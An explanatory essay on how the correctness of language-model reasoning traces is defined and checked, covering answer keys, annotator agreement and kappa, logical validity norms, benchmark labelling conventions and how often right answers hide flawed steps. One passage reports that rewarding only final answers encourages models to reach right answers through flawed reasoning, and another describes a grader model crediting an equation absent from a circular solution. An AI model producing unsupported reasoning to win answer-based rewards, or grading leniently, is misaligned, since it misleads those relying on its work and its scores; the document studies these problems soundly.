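# Ground truth for language model reasoning: how correct inference is defined and checked

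## Reasoning traces, ground truth and reference standards

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before giving an answer, and people rely on these steps in mathematics, programming and science. The steps can be fluent but poorly reasoned, so an evaluator has to compare them with something: a stored answer, a person's judgment of each line, a program that checks formal proofs, a panel of experts, the laws of probability, actual outcomes, or another model's assessment.

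Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, describe how developers use scores for reasoning in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to favour whatever earned it a high score. Developers also use these scores to pick the best of several attempts at a problem. If the scores reward bad reasoning, later models may learn to produce it.

### One problem and four traces

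Jeff collects toy cars and trucks. He has twice as many cars as trucks, and 60 vehicles in all. How many trucks has he?

The problem comes from *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well models and people grade solutions to mathematics problems. The answer is 20, since 20 trucks and 40 cars make 60 vehicles. The table shows four ways a model might reach an answer. The circular trace is condensed from a solution in the study, and the other three are invented.

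| | Valid trace | Circular trace | Slip trace | Cancelling trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Call the number of trucks t. Then there are 2t cars. | The ratio and the total settle how many trucks there must be. | Call the number of trucks t. Then there are 2t cars. | Call the number of trucks t. Then there are 2t cars. |
| Step 2 | t + 2t = 3t | 20 is the one number that, with its double for the cars, completes the 60. | t + 2t = 4t | t + 2t = 4t |
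| Step 3 | 3t = 60 | With any other number, this would be a different collection. | 4t = 60 | 4t = 60 |
| Step 4 | t = 60 ÷ 3 = 20 | So the number must be 20. | t = 60 ÷ 4 = 15 | t = 60 ÷ 4 = 20 |
| Final answer | 20 | 20 | 15 | 20 |

A premise is a claim that an argument starts from, here the ratio and the total. A conclusion is the claim it arrives at, and an inference is the move from premises to conclusion. The reasoning trace, which many papers call a chain of thought, is the text a model writes between the question and its final answer. A trace usually contains several inferences, with the conclusion of one becoming a premise of the next. In the valid trace, "3t = 60" is the conclusion of step 3 and a premise of step 4.

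A step is one unit of a trace that makes a claim and that a reader can judge against what came before it. The boundaries between steps are partly a matter of convention. Lee and Hockenmaier note that evaluators often divide traces at the end of a sentence or at a blank line, but that models format their working differently depending on their training text, so the same rule gives long steps for one model and short ones for another. Some researchers divide by grammatical structure instead, or have a language model divide the trace. The choice affects the proportion of steps counted as bad. The slip trace has one bad step in four as the table divides it, but one in two if steps 1 and 2 form one sentence and steps 3 and 4 form another.

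A step is valid if it follows from the problem and the earlier steps. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. In the slip trace, only step 2 fails to follow. Steps 3 and 4 follow from step 2, since 4t = 60 does give 15. A judge who checks whether each step is true will therefore correctly reject three steps, while one who checks whether each step follows will correctly reject only step 2.

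The cancelling trace contains the same incorrect addition, followed by an incorrect division that happens to undo the error. If Jeff's total were changed to 80, there would be no reason to expect the two errors to cancel again. In *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026) use such compensating errors to argue that the correctness of the reasoning and the correctness of the answer are separate questions, with four possible combinations. The table has no example of correct reasoning with a wrong answer, which a model would produce if it derived 20 correctly and then wrote down 40, the number of cars. The paper proposes a scoring method and reports no results for it, but the distinction does not depend on such results.

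It is harder to say precisely what is wrong with the circular trace. If the premises hold, the number of trucks must be 20, so the conclusion follows in the strict logical sense. But the trace gives no way for a person who did not already know the number to find it. Theories of validity differ over whether that is a fault in the inference or only in the presentation. All of these verdicts concern the text as written. Whether a trace reports the computation that produced the answer, which researchers call its faithfulness, is a separate question.

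### Ground truth and what stands in for it

Ground truth is the fact of whether an inference is correct. The sum t + 2t is 3t, and step 2 of the slip trace would be wrong even if nobody read it. An evaluator cannot feed that fact into a scoring program, so the evaluator compares the model's output with a reference standard, such as an answer key, a label on a step, the output of a proof checker or a rating. Medicine uses the term in the same way. *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, a paper on the reporting of medical research, describes test-accuracy studies as comparing a test's results with a reference standard. Researchers in that field distinguish the standard from the disease itself.

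For the toy-car problem, the easiest standard to apply is an answer key that holds the number 20. The valid, circular and cancelling traces pass, and the slip trace fails. The key grades every final answer correctly but doesn't check the working, which is why Lee and Hockenmaier call answer accuracy insufficient as a measure of reasoning. A key can also be wrong. If whoever typed it misread the question and entered 40, the valid trace would fail even though the correct answer would still be 20.

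A reader who checks the steps should judge reasoning better than an answer key does, but the reader's verdict is also a reference standard, and it can be wrong. Sun and colleagues gave the full version of the circular solution to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, with instructions to grade strictly on the validity of the reasoning, from 0 to 3. Astra gave it a 3. It credited the solution with an equation that appears nowhere in it, t + 2t = 60, and treated the invented principles that pad it out, such as a "Law of Categorical Consistency", as harmless.

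The grade can be defended, since 20 and its double do make 60 and a generous teacher might read the solution as a check of its own answer. Sun and colleagues count the solution as flawed. This is also a judgment, but it seems the better one, because the solution never works out the sum or shows why no other number will do. They had asked a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, to write solutions that reach the right answer by empty or circular reasoning, and then went through the results by hand. The label they used to assess the grader therefore rests on how they made the item and on their own inspection of it.

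### Reliable and still wrong

When people supply the labels, researchers can most easily measure whether those people agree. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, explains why researchers settle for this. Written guidelines define what counts as a correct label, but no set of correct labels exists to check the annotators' labels against. Researchers instead check whether the labelling process is reliable, meaning that different people who apply the same guidelines to the same items produce the same labels. Agreement is evidence of reliability only if the annotators use written guidelines, work separately, come from a population that the researchers can describe, and label a sample that represents the rest of the material.

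In a set of lecture slides, Artstein (2012) argues that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for correct labels, using the example of a mercury thermometer that gives consistent readings but may be badly calibrated. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, use the example of two witnesses to the same event, who may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

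The toy cars example can easily be made into such a case. Suppose the guidelines tell judges to pass a solution if its answer is right and it contains no false statement. Two careful judges will both pass the circular trace every time, since every sentence in it is true. They agree perfectly that the trace meets the guidelines, but the guidelines leave out what an evaluator of reasoning most wants to know, which is whether the steps support the answer.

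Judges can also make mistakes under sensible guidelines. Sun and colleagues recruited 195 people in the United States to grade solutions to school-level problems, and found that their accuracy was close to chance when the flaw was a missing step, even though the instructions included graded examples. Hiring more graders of the same kind would not help much, because if each is right about half the time, a majority vote among them is also right about half the time.

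Low agreement between judges is strong evidence of a problem with a reference standard, though high agreement is only weak evidence that the standard is sound. If two judges following the same guidelines label a step differently, then either at least one of them is wrong or the labelling scheme does not suit the material, as Artstein and Poesio observe.

### Correcting agreement for chance

The obvious measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two judges give the same verdict. For reasoning steps it flatters them. Most steps in a competent model's trace are correct, so two judges who write "correct" nearly every time will agree nearly every time, even if neither has read a line. Researchers therefore usually report a corrected figure, kappa:

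κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The bottom of the fraction is the most that two judges could achieve beyond chance, and the top is what they did achieve. Kappa is 1 when they always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as chance would have it, and negative when they do worse than that. To find chance agreement, one takes the rate at which each judge uses each verdict, multiplies the two judges' rates for the same verdict, and adds up the products. (That is Cohen's version. Fleiss's kappa pools the judges' rates before multiplying, and the two versions coincide when the rates are equal.)

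Suppose two judges label 100 steps. They agree on 90 of them, and each calls 85 steps correct and 15 incorrect. If they were labelling at random at those rates, both would say "correct" on 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 of the steps and both would say "incorrect" on 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. Chance agreement is the total, 0.745. So

κ = (0.90 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745) = 0.155 ÷ 0.255 ≈ 0.61

The drop from 90% to 0.61 reflects how often the judges disagreed about which steps to reject. The numbers imply that both accepted 80 steps, both rejected 10, and each rejected 5 that the other accepted. Of the 20 steps that at least one judge rejected, they agreed on only half. Since the purpose of labelling steps is mostly to find the bad ones, 0.61 is the less misleading figure.

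The threshold for acceptable agreement is a convention. Artstein reports that computational linguists generally accept values above 0.8 as reliable and tolerate somewhat lower ones in some circumstances, but says the meaning of intermediate values is not very clear. The judges' agreement in the example is below both 0.8 and the more lenient threshold of 0.67 that some researchers have used.

Correcting for chance agreement matters more as errors become rarer. Artstein and Poesio give an example in which two judges each put 95% of items in the same category. Chance agreement is then 90.5%, so judges who agree on 90% of items are doing slightly worse than chance. As a model improves, more of its steps are correct, and raw percentage agreement becomes a weaker measure of how reliably people check them.

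A raw percentage of agreement is almost impossible to interpret without knowing how often the observers gave each rating, because those rates determine how much agreement chance alone would produce. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* describes a panel that reviewed whether a series of caesarean sections had been appropriate, in which pairs of observers agreed on between 60% and 82.5% of cases. If both observers in a pair called 80% of the operations appropriate, chance alone would produce 68% agreement, which is more than the lowest pair reached.

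Kappa can overstate agreement when researchers pool unlike material. Artstein imagines two annotators who look for offers ("Would you like some tea?") among 100 questions and 100 statements. On a close relative of kappa, they score 0.06 for the questions and 0.19 for the statements, both poor. When the two sets are pooled, the same labels score 0.70, because the annotators can at least tell a question from a statement. The same problem could arise with a set of traces that mixes easy sums with hard proofs. Judges who reject most of the hard steps and pass most of the easy ones would get a respectable overall score while hardly agreeing on which of the hard steps are wrong.

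### Three senses of independence from judgement

Every standard described so far involves someone's judgement, because a person wrote the answer key, drafted the guidelines or read the steps. A standard "independent of judgement", whether a person's or a model's, can mean at least three things.

- Independence of scoring: nobody exercises judgement when the scoring takes place. A program that compares a model's final answer with a stored "20", character by character, has this.
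- Independence of specification: nobody exercised judgement in setting the standard. A candidate, at first sight, is a key to sums that a program draws at random and works out for itself.
- Independence of fact: correctness does not consist in anyone's judgement. Twenty trucks and 40 cars make 60 vehicles whatever anybody thinks, whereas winning a figure-skating competition consists in getting the judges' marks.

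A standard can have one of these without the others. The key with 40 typed in by mistake has independence of scoring, because the program applies it without judgement, even though the standard came from a person's misreading. When a teacher marks the four traces by eye, the scoring depends entirely on her judgement, but the fact she is trying to get right, that t + 2t is not 4t, does not depend on her.

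## What makes an inference correct

A teacher can mark t + 2t = 4t wrong without a theory of inference, but she needs one to judge a circular reasoning trace, in which every sentence is true and the conclusion follows, yet something seems to be missing. Whether she passes it depends on her norm, the rule she uses to sort good inferences from bad ones. Logicians, philosophers and benchmark builders use several norms, and an inference that is good under one is sometimes bad under another.

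### Validity and soundness

The strictest norm is deductive validity, which logicians define in two ways. On the semantic definition, an argument is valid if there is no case in which its premises are all true and its conclusion is false. On the proof-theoretic definition, it is valid if the conclusion can be derived from the premises using a fixed list of rules that depend only on the form of the sentences.

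*FOLIO* (Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of hand-written logic problems, includes a problem with three premises. There are six types of wild turkey (Eastern, Osceola, Gould's, Merriam's, Rio Grande and Ocellated), Tom is a wild turkey, and he is none of the first five types. The conclusion is that Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey.

The semantic test is to look for a counterexample, a case in which the premises hold and Tom is not Ocellated. Tom would then be a wild turkey outside all six types, which would make the first premise false. So there is no counterexample, and the argument is valid. A proof starts by applying the general premise to Tom, which gives "Tom is Eastern, or Osceola, or Gould's, or Merriam's, or Rio Grande, or Ocellated". It then rules out the first five types by disjunctive syllogism, the rule that leads from "p or q" and "not p" to "q".

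FOLIO uses first-order logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not", "if", "all" and "some". Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem of 1930 implies that, for this logic, the same arguments are correct under both definitions. The definitions still suggest different ways to grade the circular trace. The trace passes if the grader checks only whether the conclusion follows, but it fails if she checks whether the trace derives the conclusion, because a derivation exists but isn't in the trace. The second check is better for grading a model's working, since a model could pass the first by just stating the right answer.

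A sound argument is valid and has true premises. "All vehicles have engines; bicycles are vehicles; so bicycles have engines" is valid but unsound. Soundness hardly applies to inferences about Tom, because he is an invented bird, and a benchmark of invented stories can only test validity.

### Inferences that new information can undo

A valid argument stays valid whatever premises are added, but new information can overturn most everyday inferences. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) studied natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. In one of the pairs they print, the premise is that a young girl is holding her teddy bear while riding a pony, and the hypothesis, that the bear attacks, is labeled false.

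A reader assumes that a teddy bear mentioned in a sentence is not attacking anyone, because teddy bears are toys. No rule of first-order logic excludes an attack, and the reader would reconsider on learning that the sentence came from a horror story. Philosophers call this kind of support defeasible, meaning that the inference is good given the information available, but a reasoner can properly withdraw it when more arrives.

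Researchers built natural language inference around defeasible support. Under an influential 2006 definition by Ido Dagan and colleagues, quoted by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, one text entails another if people who read the first would normally conclude that the second is very probably true, given ordinary language and background knowledge. Critics wanted the definition to specify how much world knowledge a reader may use. Others replied that untrained people should judge the sentences naturally, since the aim was to model the inferences people make in practice. The field has mostly taken the second approach, so "entails" in this task includes many inferences that a logician would not count as entailment. The rules of probability determine how likely the hypothesis (the second text) must be.

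### Logic as advice to a reasoner

Suppose that Jeff had 66 vehicles and a model again added t and 2t to get 4t. It would then derive 4t = 66 and t = 16.5. Each of these later steps follows from the one before, but a sensible reasoner would notice that Jeff can't have 16.5 trucks and go back to look for the mistake.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman based a general objection on cases of this kind. He argued that logic concerns relations between statements, while a theory of reasoning concerns how people should form and revise beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* sets out the simplest principle that might connect the two: if a person's beliefs logically imply A, she ought to believe A. Under this principle, someone who believes p and "if p then q" ought to believe q. But if she has excellent evidence against q, she may do better to give up p.

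The principle also requires far too many beliefs. Anyone who believes that she is wearing blue socks would have to believe that either she is wearing blue socks or pigs can fly, along with infinitely many other useless consequences. Some consequences are impossible to derive in practice, because their shortest proofs have more steps than there are protons in the visible universe.

In *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, Steinberger (2018) names John MacFarlane and Hartry Field among the philosophers who have tried to rehabilitate the traditional view. MacFarlane mapped the alternatives to the simple principle. He called them bridge principles because each connects a fact about what follows from what with a claim about what someone should believe. They vary in whether the person ought to, may or merely has reason to comply, in whether she must believe the conclusion or only avoid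 disbelieving it, and in how much of the sentence the "ought" governs. The combinations yield eighteen principles.

- Wide-scope obligation: if A₁, …, Aₙ entail C, then S ought to see to it that, if S believes A₁, …, Aₙ, S believes C.
- Wide-scope reason against disbelief: if A₁, …, Aₙ entail C, then S has reason to see to it that S believes A₁, …, Aₙ only if S does not disbelieve C.

The wide-scope obligation handles the half-truck example. It prohibits believing 4t = 66 (and the rules of arithmetic) without believing t = 16.5, so the reasoner can comply by giving up 4t = 66, as she should. But the principle fails in the socks example, because it requires someone who believes that her socks are blue either to add the belief about socks or pigs or to stop believing that her socks are blue.

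A person who has never considered whether she is wearing blue socks or pigs can fly does not disbelieve it, so the reason against disbelief does not apply to her. The preface paradox is a harder case. An author has researched every claim in her book and believes each one, but she knows that long books contain errors, so she disbelieves that all the claims are true. Her beliefs are inconsistent, but they also seem reasonable. Under this principle she has a reason to avoid the combination, but her knowledge of how often authors err can outweigh that reason. She would be at fault if the principle used "ought" instead of "has reason".

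The drawback is that the principle requires very little. A student who has correctly reached 3t = 60 satisfies it even without forming any view about t. As stated, both principles apply even to consequences that nobody could work out, though we can restrict them to entailments that the person knows about.

Harman's point implies that a valid step in a reasoning trace need not be a good one. "There are 20 trucks or pigs can fly" follows from t = 20, so a grader who checks only validity would have to accept it. Conversely, a trace that reaches 16.5 trucks, then goes back and corrects the addition, contains a bad step but may be good reasoning. Harman's examples are weaker objections to the narrower rule that, when a problem calls for a proof, the conclusion should not rest on a step that doesn't support it. Evaluators therefore have better grounds for rejecting an invalid step than for rewarding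 a valid one.

### One puzzle, two answer keys

Even under strict deduction, the correct label can depend on how a dataset treats statements that can't be proved from the given sentences. In *ProofWriter*, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) trained a language model to answer questions about small sets of facts and rules in English, using data built under two conventions. Under the closed-world convention, any statement that does not follow from the given sentences counts as false. Under the open-world convention, it counts as unknown unless the sentences contradict it.

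In one of their examples, slightly shortened, the facts are that Erin is young, Charlie is big and blue, and Dave is white. The rules are that anyone young and not kind is big, anyone blue is kind, kind people are young, and anyone big and young is quiet. If these facts and rules are the whole puzzle, three questions about it have the following answers.

| Question | Closed-world key | Open-world key |
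|---|---|---|
| Is Charlie quiet? | True | True |
| Is Dave young? | False | Unknown |
| Is Erin quiet? | True | Unknown |

Charlie is blue, so he is kind and therefore young, and since he is also big, he is quiet. Nothing in the puzzle makes Dave young, so the answer is False on the closed-world reading and Unknown on the open-world reading. Nothing proves that Erin is kind either, so on the closed-world reading she isn't. Since she is young and not kind, she is big, and since she is big and young, she is quiet. The closed-world convention therefore lets a missing fact support a positive conclusion. On the open-world reading, the argument stops at its first step because Erin might be kind.

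A model that answers Unknown to the question about Erin has reasoned correctly on one reading and would be marked wrong on the other. Someone has to choose the reading, but once the puzzle's author has stated it, the answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A model that hasn't been told which reading applies can only guess.

FOLIO uses the open-world reading. It labels "Joey is a wild turkey" Unknown because no premise mentions Joey. Later papers, such as *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (2026), call this label Uncertain. Han and colleagues also added, by hand, premises that a proof needs but that people leave out when writing stories. One such premise is that if one place lies in a second and the second lies in a third, then the first lies in the third.

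In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) audited the 275 problems in FOLIO's validation set and found that an automatic solver's answers, computed from the original formulas, differed from the printed labels 18% of the time. They attributed most of these mismatches to faulty translations into formal language. About 2% came from inferences that need background knowledge the story never states, and it is unclear whether a reasoner may assume that knowledge. In those cases, a careful reader could defend either True or Unknown.

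Contradictory premises make the choice of logic itself matter. Suppose that someone adds "Tom is an Eastern wild turkey" to the turkey story, which already says that he isn't. In classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, it now follows that Joey is a wild turkey:

1. Tom is an Eastern wild turkey, so either Tom is an Eastern wild turkey or Joey is a wild turkey.
2. Tom is not an Eastern wild turkey, so Joey is a wild turkey.

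The same two steps can prove that Joey is not a wild turkey, or any other statement. The semantic definition gives the same result, because contradictory premises cannot all be true in any case, so there is no case where the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

Many people find this absurd, and relevance logics, which require premises to bear on the conclusion, block it. In most of these logics, disjunctive syllogism, the rule in line 2, is not valid in general, so Joey's status stays Unknown. But the proof about Tom in the original story used that rule five times. A relevance logician who wants to keep the label True for the conclusion about Tom must either read "or" in a stronger sense or assume that the premises are consistent.

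Approaches to contradiction differ. *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* describes a clean-up of FOLIO that first checks whether each problem's premises are consistent, then sends the inconsistent problems for repair. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the model to answer Uncertain if its reasoning leads to conflicting conclusions. The instruction is sensible, but it departs from classical logic, in which contradictory premises prove both the statement and its negation.

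Some philosophers, called logical pluralists, think that more than one logic is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes J.C. Beall and Greg Restall's version, in which "no case" in the definition of validity can refer to different sorts of case, each giving a different logic. It also raises the objection that if two logics both preserve truth, and one allows every inference the other does and more, anyone who wants true beliefs has a reason to prefer the stronger one. Pluralists may have an answer, but the author of a benchmark still has to choose a logic and state which one it is.

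### What competent people infer

A problem that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s shows the difficulty with defining a correct inference as one that competent people would make. Four cards on a table show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to say which cards one must turn over to find out whether it is true that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

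The cards to turn over are A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The 4 doesn't need checking, because the rule allows either a vowel or a consonant behind it. In the usual experiments only a small minority of people get this right, and many choose A and 4, or A alone. But when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and the cards show beer, cola, 25 and 16, most people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. If a correct inference were whatever most people infer, the right answer would change with the subject matter, even though the two rules have the same logical form.

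People who choose the 4 may not be competent, but if competence is defined as choosing A and 7, then the standard is logic and people's opinions add nothing to it. An evaluator could instead count only the answers that people would stand by once someone had explained the problem to them. This is a better proposal, but the standard would then come from the explanation, which is that a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. People who turn the 4 may instead be following another reasonable norm, such as looking for the card most likely to be informative. The evaluator would then still have to choose between the two norms.

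Inferences in ordinary language often have no such explanation to settle whether they are correct. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and showed each pair to 50 people, who rated it on a slider that ran from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing raters who were unreliable or gave few ratings, and pairs with too few usable ratings, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

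They reasoned that if each pair had one true answer and the disagreement were only noise, the ratings would form a single bell curve around that answer. For each pair they fitted both a single curve and a mixture that could have several peaks, then tested how well each predicted ten ratings they had held back. A single curve was enough for most pairs, but 20% had a second group of raters with more than a fifth of the total weight. In one such pair, raters disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful.

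In a separate experiment, giving people more context did not make them agree more. The variance of their ratings was 0.34 when they compared single words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 when the premise was a whole paragraph. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this result exploratory, because longer texts are also more tiring to judge. Their measure of whether raters split into distinct groups, which fatigue should affect less, rose between words and sentences but not between sentences and paragraphs.

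The 20% figure depends on the datasets, so it is not a general rate of disagreement about inference. Raters also received deliberately minimal instructions, so some may have judged what must be true and others what was probably true. They would then be disagreeing more about which standard to apply than about the sentences. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a majority vote always recovers one right answer.

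Later work has mostly used ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels for each item. It overstates how often people disagree in general, because its items from two standard inference datasets are ones on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) includes an item with the premise that tourist information offices can be very helpful and the hypothesis that some of them are very unhelpful. Of the 100 annotators, 25 said that the hypothesis follows from the premise, 26 that it contradicts the premise, and 49 that it does neither. A logician would agree with the 49. The 25 may have taken "can be" to suggest that some offices aren't helpful, which is a reasonable reading in conversation.

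Choi tested 3,113 ChaosNLI items and found that logical words such as "not" and "most" explain only a few percent of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest seems to come from differences between annotators. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that annotators of one inference dataset differ in how often they use each label and in which other annotators they tend to agree with. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) compared the reasons annotators gave and found that people who reason in the same way tend to choose the same label, though a shared label is weaker evidence of a shared reason.

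These findings support using people's answers as the standard for what a sentence conveys, provided that the evaluator keeps the spread of those answers. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does this by using ChaosNLI to measure how closely a model's predicted probabilities match the distribution of human labels. Most training still aims for one label, and *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) notes that developers optimise language models to predict the majority's choice. In the tourist offices example, that would treat 51 of the 100 annotators as mistaken.

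### Believable conclusions

People also judge validity poorly when they have opinions about the conclusion. "All fire engines are vehicles; some vehicles are red; so some fire engines are red" sounds fine but is invalid, because the red vehicles might all be buses. The argument that bicycles have engines is valid even though it sounds wrong. Psychologists call this influence of subject matter and belief on logical judgement a content effect.

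Language models show this effect too. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) compared models with people on natural language inference, syllogisms (arguments with two premises, like the two above) and Wason's cards. Both did better when the content supported the logically correct answer. Those models are now very old, but *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models with four styles of prompt and found that most still did better when logic agreed with intuition. The models were better at judging logical form than at judging whether a conclusion was plausible, which is the reverse of the human pattern. So the direction of their bias is human-like, but their overall abilities are less so. The effect may be smaller in the strongest models of 2026, which came later.

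Researchers have begun to build this into their scoring. A shared task at SemEval-2026, a competition for language-processing systems, asked entrants to label syllogisms valid or invalid. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), a description of one entry, gives the scoring rule:

score = accuracy ÷ (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

The content effect measures how much believability affects a system's answers. A system with 90% accuracy and no content effect scores 90. With a content effect of 1 on the task's scale, its accuracy is divided by 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69, and the score falls to 53. The penalty is severe, but it exposes a reliance on plausibility that accuracy alone can hide when most of a test's valid arguments have believable conclusions.

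The penalty makes sense because the task asks about validity. Outside such a test, it is good reasoning to hear that bicycles have engines and start to doubt that all vehicles do, for the reason Harman gave. It would still be a mistake to call the argument invalid.

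## The correct final answer as evidence of correct reasoning

Scoring a model by its final answer avoids most disputes about what makes an inference good. Someone who checks a model's answer to the toy-car problem against the stored answer of 20 doesn't have to decide whether a circular trace is valid or how much background knowledge a step may use. But a right answer is only indirect evidence about the reasoning, and the strength of that evidence varies a great deal with the model and the problems.

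### Matching an answer to the key

To check a model's final answer against an answer key, a program first has to find it. This is easy when the model is instructed to put the answer in a marked box, as it usually is. Comparing the answer with the stored one is harder. If the stored answer is 20, a model might correctly write "20", "20 trucks", "twenty" or "60/3", but a program that compares characters accepts only the first. A rule-based checker converts mathematical expressions to a standard form and tests whether they are equal. A language model can also check whether the two answers mean the same thing.

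In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how well these checkers work. They took questions from 41 sources, collected responses from 22 models, and had at least two people judge each response against the answer key, with a third settling disagreements. The resulting test has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response. The table gives the accuracy of math-verify, a widely used rule-based checker, and of the best language model they tried.

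| Type of answer | math-verify | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 83.6% | 97.6% |
| Algebraic expression | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| Multiple choice | 19.4% | 99.0% |
| Short text | 8.6% | 92.6% |
| Average | 45.9% | 95.8% |

Half of the responses are correct, so a checker that rejected everything would score 50%. Math-verify scored as low as 8.6%, which suggests that it often returned no usable result for words and option letters, and that these cases counted as errors. It does much better on the numbers and expressions it was built for.

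Yan and colleagues also assembled a harder set of 1,000 responses on which five language models had split three to two. The best checker, GPT-4o, scored 72.6%, only slightly more than the 70.9% it would have scored by rejecting every response, since 709 were wrong. The checkers often rejected responses that listed the right values in a different order or left an expression unsimplified. All of these checkers date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are probably better. But scoring is no longer independent when a language model matches the answers, even though the answer key is fixed.

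### The case for scoring by the answer

Checking answers against a key takes little effort, and a program that compares strings returns the same result every time. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform, cites the scalability and reliability of automatic checking as the reason for keeping final-answer competitions. Developers also rely on answer checking. DeepSeek, for example, trained its R1-Zero model with rewards for correct answers and proper formatting, and did not evaluate the reasoning in the traces.

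A key also makes the checker's job easier. When Yan and colleagues withheld the stored answers, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9%.

People agree more about answers than about reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) had six annotators separately grade 18 solutions to hard physics questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step went wrong first. Evaluators who read traces instead of using an answer key therefore lose some reliability.

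### From a right answer to valid reasoning

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a trace is valid (V) when its answer is right (R):

P(V | R) = P(R | V) P(V) ÷ [P(R | V) P(V) + P(R | not V) P(not V)]

Suppose 60% of a model's traces are valid, valid traces reach the right answer 98% of the time, and invalid ones do so 25% of the time, the success rate of blind guessing among four options. Of 1,000 traces, 600 are valid, and 588 of those reach the right answer. So do 100 of the 400 invalid traces. The probability that a right answer came from valid reasoning is therefore 588 ÷ 688, or about 0.85.

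Now suppose that only 10% of the traces are valid, but the answer key is the same and the problems are just as easy to guess. Valid traces then produce 98 right answers and invalid ones produce 225, so the probability that a right answer came from a valid trace falls to 98 ÷ 323, or about 0.30.

In both cases, a right answer multiplies the odds that the trace is valid by 0.98 ÷ 0.25, or about 3.9. This is useful evidence, but if few traces are valid to begin with, most of those with right answers can still be invalid. A wrong answer is stronger evidence that a trace is invalid. In the 60% case, only 12 of the 312 traces with wrong answers are valid, which is less than 4%.

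A benchmark score can rise because more of a model's reasoning is valid or because its flawed reasoning reaches the right answer more often. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu et al., 2025) approximates a model's expected score as α + ε(1 − α), where α is the share of traces with valid reasoning and ε is the chance that a flawed trace gets the right answer, assuming that valid traces always do. With α = 0.6 and ε = 0.25, the score is 70%. It would rise to 80% if α rose to about 0.73 or if ε rose to 0.5. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer encourages both changes.

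One example comes from a model's training. Four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit and has a different weight. The task is to find the minimum number of weighings on a balance needed to identify it. The model began by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins, and drew conclusions from which side was heavier. Those conclusions have no support, because genuine coins would put 3 grams on one side and 8 on the other. The model's final answer of two weighings was correct, and a scorer would have given it full marks.

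### How often right answers hide errors

The best recent measurement comes from Yeadon and colleagues' main study. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each worked through the same 79 physics questions in numbered steps. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions. Physicists annotated about three-quarters of the 237 traces, and two language models separately debated all of them. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label.

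| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No error in the trace | 130 | 0 |
| At least one error | 24 | 83 |

Of the 154 right answers, 130 (84%) came with clean traces. About 55% of the traces were clean, and 22% of the flawed ones reached the right answer. These two rates are also close to those in the example above.

However, most of the 24 hidden errors did little harm. In eight traces, the model made the mistake on an exploratory path or repaired it before concluding. Seven mistakes were in side remarks, and seven were slips in calculation that could not have changed the answer. Only two traces lacked a valid argument for their answer. One of these two questions asked how a mute on a violin's bridge changes a certain resonance frequency. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases, but amplitude is a different quantity. The frequency goes down because the mute adds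 mass.

The result therefore depends on what counts as valid reasoning. If any false step makes a trace invalid, 84% of the traces with correct answers were valid. If only a failure in the argument supporting the answer makes a trace invalid, 152 of 154 were valid, or 99%. The second standard seems better for most purposes, since a corrected mistake, as in the half-truck example, doesn't necessarily make the reasoning invalid. Both figures may be somewhat high, because the people and models who labelled the traces knew the correct answers, and errors are easier to miss in a solution that reaches the right answer. The physicists and the debating models also agreed on whether a trace contained an error only 79% of the time.

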